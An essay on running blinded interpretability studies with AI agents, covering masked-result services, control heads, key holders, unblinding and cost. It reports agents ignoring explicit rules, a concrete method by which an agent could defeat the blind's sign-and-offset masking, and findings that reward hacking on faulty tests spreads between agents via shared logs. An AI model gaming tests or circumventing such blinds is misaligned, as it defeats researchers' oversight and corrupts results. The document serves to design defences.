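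For each question, participants stated how confident they were in each answer before seeing the model's choice, after seeing it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research without AI help. During the research, their confidence in the model's wrong answers rose on average, though by less than their confidence in its correct answers. Many treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as support. One participant wrongly concluded that the model's answer must be right after finding nothing that "specifically disputed" it.

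Half of the participants also received a list of questions to research, which the same model had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the 74% for those without it. Someone who accepted every answer from the model would have scored 75%. For the wrong answers, experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

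Only 12 of the model's answers were wrong, so a few questions with misleading search results could have strongly affected the findings. Recchia and colleagues also caution that the bias may be weaker among experts or on easier questions. Interpretability researchers know their field better than these participants knew surgery or Lojban, and they can run experiments instead of searching the web. But they may have more reason to trust the agent, since current models are far more capable than GPT-4.

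Replacing the human checker with an AI does not remove the problem. Brown and colleagues showed that a false note from a supposed authority changed AI judges' verdicts. With either kind of checker, researchers could withhold the agent's conclusion at first. For example, a reviewer could look at the attention patterns and patching results for head 9.9, write down what the head seems to do, and only then read that the agent called it a name mover.

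## How would a blinded interpretability study run by AI agents work?

No published study seems to have randomly assigned interpretability agents to blinded and open conditions. Some researchers have blinded the judges of explanations. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, had people and AI models rate explanations of a vision model's features without knowing which method produced them. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), experts rated 54 hypotheses from three methods in random order, without seeing where each came from. Others have compared agents under different conditions without blinding. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, gave some agents tools for reading a model's activations and found that these agents predicted the effects of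 editing a prompt no better than agents that only read the transcript.

The design described here is therefore an illustration. It combines the physicists' methods with practices from recent studies in which AI agents worked with sealed data.

### Keeping the model behind a service

Physicists can hide a result by withholding some of the data or one number in the formula. This is harder in interpretability, because anyone who has the weights can usually repeat the experiment on the model in seconds. If a key holder hides the effect of patching head 9.9, an agent with the weights can load the model and measure it, perhaps only to check that its code works.

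Telling an agent not to look at the blinded data is weak protection, because agents on long projects often lose track of such rules. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code carry out complete blind analyses of old collider data, relying on a standing instruction to "never access signal region data until explicitly told unblinding is approved". They report no breach. But in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to write a research paper, and the agents ignored explicit rules on how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be.

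It is safer to have a separate program hold the model's weights, run the experiments the agent requests, and return masked results. This would not change the agent's work much, since the agent Haklay and colleagues built already sent its requests to separate software.

*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) is the closest working example. Claude Code agents added attention heads and neurons to small language models to give them new abilities, such as multiplying 20-digit numbers. An agent could run the model only through a tool, which allowed 50 passes of up to 512 prompts each. For multiplication, the agent could practise on numbers of up to six digits. For longer numbers, the tool returned only the accuracy at each length, and file permissions kept the agent from reading the test problems.

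These agents could still read the weights and simulate parts of the network in their own code, but that did not expose the test problems Rivadeneira Quintero needed to hide. A blinded interpretability study hides how the model behaves, which an agent can calculate from the weights, so the service must withhold them. The agent also needs to work without internet access, or it could download a public model and run the experiment on it.

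### Matching the physicists' methods to a model

A family of prompts withheld from the agent is the equivalent of a hidden signal region. Suppose an agent studies attention head 9.9 on sentences about giving, while the service blocks all sentences about lending and selling. The agent must predict what the head will do on the blocked sentences before anyone runs them. Researchers can write as many of these sentences as they need, and they know in advance where the effect should appear.

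The match is imperfect. Physicists use the events around the hidden region to estimate the background inside it, whereas sentences about giving probably contain the same effect as sentences about lending, so an agent that has studied one family can guess much of the result for the other. Closed prompts test whether an explanation generalises, but they do not hide from the agent whether the head moves names at all.

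Researchers could close a whole layer instead, but later layers receive its output, so an agent could detect the effect there. Networks also contain redundant pathways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the hydra effect, in which removing a component can leave the model's behaviour unchanged because others compensate. A component in an open layer could therefore look unimportant because one in the closed layer had compensated for its removal.

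A hidden sign and offset are easy to add, but an agent can easily undo them. Suppose patching a head changes the logit difference by 0.6, and the service multiplies every effect by −1 and adds 2.3. The agent sees 1.7. It can then replace the head's activation with the identical activation from the same text. The true effect must be zero, so the service displays 2.3 and the agent knows the offset. To find the sign, the agent can replace a layer's entire output with the output from a text that has the opposite answer. The model must then switch to that answer, so the agent knows which way the true value moved and can compare that with the displayed value.

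An agent might notice the offset even without looking for it. Most heads contribute almost nothing to any one task, so a list of effects for all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small would cluster around 2.3 instead of zero. Xie and colleagues found that strong models could undo a similar disguise of horse-racing data.

Klein and Roodman advised making a blind as simple and narrow as possible, so the service could disguise a single number, such as the average effect of a group of heads on the closed prompts. It would show effects on the open prompts without disguise. On the closed prompts, the agent could vary only a few listed choices, such as which malformed sentences to exclude. As at KTeV, it would see the size of any resulting change but not the direction.

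Control components can serve as injected signals. The key holder mixes components that have no learned role with those from the trained model, and the agent has to explain all of them without knowing which are which. This works only if the controls look real. A completely random network is easy to recognise because it produces nonsense. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists milder options, including randomising one block of a trained network or using a copy from partway through training. The partly trained copy is more convincing, but it may already contain some of the mechanism, in which case the agent would be right to explain it.

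Physicists also develop an analysis on a small share of the data, and researchers could do the same with a model's components. LIGO used 10% of its data to tune one search for bursts of gravitational waves and left that part out of the final result. In GPT-2 Small, 10% of the heads is only about 14. A random 14 would contain none of the three name movers 73% of the time, so an agent could finish the development stage without seeing the kind of head it later has to recognise. The method suits sparse autoencoders better, since even a 0.5% sample of 131,072 features would contain 655. Near-duplicate features should go into the same part of the split, just as physicists set aside whole blocks of time when neighbouring events are related.

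### Exploring before testing

Researchers still need a stage in which agents can look at everything, because an agent that sees only masked results could miss something obvious, as Richter's group did with the pion decay. Agents can explore the open components and prompts freely, as long as nothing they find there counts as a test.

*What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* followed this order on a small scale. It found several possible mechanisms for addition, froze them, and then tested them on untouched data. Some failed, including components that had matched the original examples well.

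Rivadeneira Quintero labelled some sessions as development, reported them separately and never counted them in the results. Later agents received the lessons from these sessions in a manual, which was frozen before the official sessions began. An interpretability study could use a manual too, but it should cover only procedures, such as how to choose a second text for patching. Telling new agents that the late heads seem to be name movers would create the expectation that the blinding is meant to prevent.

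Each session needs to be labeled as official or development before it starts. Rivadeneira Quintero reclassified ten official sessions as development in a dated amendment made before the final test. That is far better than reclassifying them after the test, but agents could already request validation scores during their sessions, so a researcher in this position may know which sessions went badly. The service can keep the two kinds of session separate by giving each session access to either the exploratory components or the test components, but not both.

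### The study in order

Suppose a developer wants to know how many of its new model's attention heads an agent can explain. The developer starts with 20 heads from the trained model and 20 controls from a copy with randomised blocks.

#### Question and decision rule

The researchers ask whether the agent explains heads from the trained model more often than it explains controls. They have to define "explains" before the study. Here, the agent must name a role, cite the experiments that support it and state at least 80% confidence. The researchers also choose Fisher's exact test, which suits comparisons of small counts, and a significance threshold of 0.05 in advance.

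The agent must be allowed to say that it does not know. *HERA* (2026) reports a blinded trial of an agent that measured quantum devices and judged how their layers were stacked. The agent could answer "cannot tell" if it gave reasons, but a confident conclusion without specific evidence counted as a violation of the protocol. The agent also had to name the measurement that would strengthen each verdict. A human expert sealed his own conclusion so that the researchers could measure how far he and the agent agreed. Both could agree and still be wrong, but a sealed expert opinion is useful when nobody knows the true answer, as with most components of a real model.

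#### Key holder and masked data

The key holder draws the 40 heads, shuffles them and gives them codes such as Component_07. The key holder keeps the file that links codes to heads and publishes a hash of it so that nobody can change the file unnoticed. Rivadeneira Quintero had hashes of the sealed files recorded in the Bitcoin blockchain, which gives them an independent date.

The service then takes the agent's prompts and returns attention patterns and patching effects for one coded head at a time. It leaves out the model's name, the layer and the model's written answers, and rescales the effects so their typical size does not distinguish controls from real heads. Someone should first test whether another agent can tell the two apart, since masking often fails.

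#### Analysis and freezing

The agent can run the same number of experiments on every head, because without a limit it might keep testing a head until a familiar pattern appeared. The agent is also told that some heads may be controls, but not how many.

Once the agent has submitted all 40 verdicts, the service stops accepting experiments, and the researchers freeze the verdicts and the program that will score them. They can test the program on made-up labels to find errors without learning the result. The program should later run offline, as in Novák and colleagues' test. Rivadeneira Quintero used separate machines for the final test and had a script check, without displaying any scores, that every result counted exactly once.

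The software should also make early scoring impossible. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) describes a preregistered machine-learning study whose results were supposed to stay hidden until all sixty training runs had finished. The software evaluated each run as it finished, so people saw outcomes before they corrected a denominator error and issued the verdict. The paper discloses this and says that no scientific rule changed because of the outcomes, but readers have to take that on trust.

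#### Unblinding

Moreno and colleagues used three stages. The agents first worked with simulated data, then opened a random 10% of the signal region, and then stopped until a person approved the full unblinding. That person received a seven-item checklist, which included whether the analysis could recover an injected signal. They could approve, request changes or halt the study.

The same person also saw the result from the 10% sample, which could have influenced the changes they asked for. In the study of 40 heads, the reviewer should see only checks that do not depend on the labels, such as whether every verdict cites evidence. The key holder then releases the labels, and the frozen program calculates the result once.

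#### Changes after unblinding

One of Moreno and colleagues' analyses shows why late changes need disclosure. It measured how often the Higgs boson decays into particles called taus, on a scale where the standard theory predicts 1. The first unblinded result was 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent then noticed that it had assumed an arbitrary 35% uncertainty for the main background, although it had already measured that background directly. Using the measurement changed the result to 1.20 ± 1.13.

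The correction was sensible, and Moreno and colleagues reported both numbers. But 0.34 differed from 1 by only about half the uncertainty, so the result gave no reason to suspect a mistake. Nobody can know whether the agent would have found the problem if the first answer had been 1.0.

Such changes are easier to judge when researchers keep them separate from the planned analysis. *Structure Before Intelligence* (2026) marks four analyses as chosen after the results were seen, lists them in a log and never combines them with the planned ones. The trial in *HERA* logged and dated every departure from its plan, and required the researchers to publish results for all eligible devices in the order they were measured.

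### What the 40 heads would show

Suppose the agent confidently explains 16 of the 20 heads from the trained model and 12 of the 20 controls. A report that covered only the trained model would give a success rate of 80%, but the agent also found a role for 60% of the control heads, which have none.

| | 20 of each kind | 100 of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Explained in the trained model | 16 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
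| Explained among the controls | 12 (60%) | 60 (60%) |
| Difference, with approximate 95% confidence interval | 20 points (−8 to 48) | 20 points (8 to 32) |
| Two-sided Fisher p-value | 0.30 | 0.003 |

With 20 heads of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the agent were equally likely to explain both kinds, it would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. Since the agent explained 12 controls, it would have needed to explain 19 of the 20 real heads to reach significance, because 18 gives a p-value of 0.065. The same percentages with 100 heads of each kind would be strong evidence of a real difference, so the researchers should do this calculation when they choose the sample size.

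A significant difference would still leave many of the explanations in doubt. Suppose the agent explains every head that has a clear role, and 60% of those that do not. If a fraction *q* of the trained heads have a clear role, it will explain

q + 0.6 × (1 − q)

of them. Setting this equal to 0.8 gives *q* = 0.5. Only about half of the trained heads would then have a clear role, and six of the 16 confident explanations would describe roles that do not exist. The closed prompts can help to identify them, because an invented role should predict a head's behaviour poorly on new sentences.

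Without blinding, an agent could see which 20 heads were controls and answer "cannot tell" for all of them. The comparison would then give a p-value far below 0.001, even if the agent's explanations of the trained heads had not improved.

The controls should also come from several randomised copies. One hundred heads from a single copy share the same random draw, so an oddity in that copy could affect many of them, and Fisher's test would overstate the evidence.

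### Who should hold the key

The key holder's independence matters most when a developer studies its own model before a release. A colleague on another team could hold the key and keep the analysts from unknowingly steering the result, which may be enough for internal research. However, the colleague works for the same company and may want the same answer. Outsiders also couldn't check that the labels stayed hidden.

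A program can choose and encrypt the key, as in the Japanese muonium experiment, so that nobody with a stake in the result chooses it. But the people who control the computer could still read the key or rerun the program until it drew a convenient set of controls. Publishing the hash prevents later changes to the key but does not reveal how many earlier draws someone discarded.

For claims that regulators or the public will rely on, an independent auditor is a better choice to hold the key, as an outsider was for the Irvine gravity group. This is difficult in practice because the developer wants to protect the weights needed to run the experiments but should not see the key needed to mask the results.

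The two parties could divide the service between them. The agent would send a request about Component_07 to the auditor's computer, which would translate the code name and forward the request to the developer's computer. The developer would run the experiment and return the result for the auditor to mask. The auditor would never receive the weights. The developer would be able to see which heads the agent was testing, so its staff must have no way to contact the agent during the study. After unblinding, the auditor could repeat a sample of the experiments to check that the developer had reported the results honestly.

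The people who write the agent's instructions should not know the key either. Allen and Peterson found that agents' estimates shifted with the answer a user wanted, and a person who knows which heads are controls could reveal this by how they word a request.

### Why the agents should work alone

Researchers will often want several agents to analyse the same components, but agents that share notes can pass on ways to get around the blind. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by breaking their instructions. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

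Cheating spread even when an AI reviewer caught it. The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. They could see a method that worked in the rejected code. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

In a blinded study, one agent might discover that patching a head with its own activation reveals the offset. If it wrote this in a shared log, every later agent could use the trick, and a note forbidding the trick would also explain it. Vaid studied only programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates may be quite different in interpretability. But separate logs are easy to provide. Each agent can also have its own codes and offset, as the teams on the Fermilab muon experiment did, so that a leaked code would be useless to the others.

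Isolation also makes agreement between agents more informative, because none of them can copy another's hypothesis. Agents that run on the same model are still not fully independent, since they share what it learned in training. The researchers can pool the verdicts after freezing them, which keeps some of the benefit of using several agents.

A long study may need one agent to take over another's work. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation. When a new agent received only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had an empty record. Handing over short notes that the key holder has checked is therefore safer than handing over the complete log.

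### What blinding would add to the cost

The controls account for most of the extra experiments. Haklay and colleagues reported an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. At that rate, 20 heads need 284 calls, and adding 20 controls doubles this to 568. A study with 100 heads and 100 controls would need 2,840 calls, less than half of Haklay and colleagues' total.

Running the agents can be inexpensive. Each of Moreno and colleagues' blind analyses took about ten hours, including several rounds of automated review, on a subscription that cost about $200 a month. They did not measure how much of that time blinding took. More open-ended research costs more. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent $3,000 in API credits, of which it spent less than half, and separate credits for computing. Repeating a project of that size on controls could therefore cost as much as another $3,000 in API credits.

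People's time is harder to estimate. Somebody has to build the service, test the masks and hold the key, and none of these studies reports how much time that would take for a model's internals. Much of the software could be reused in later studies, but an outside auditor would have to be paid for each one. Measuring the effect of blinding would require a second group of agents to analyse the same components with the labels visible, roughly doubling the number of experiments again.
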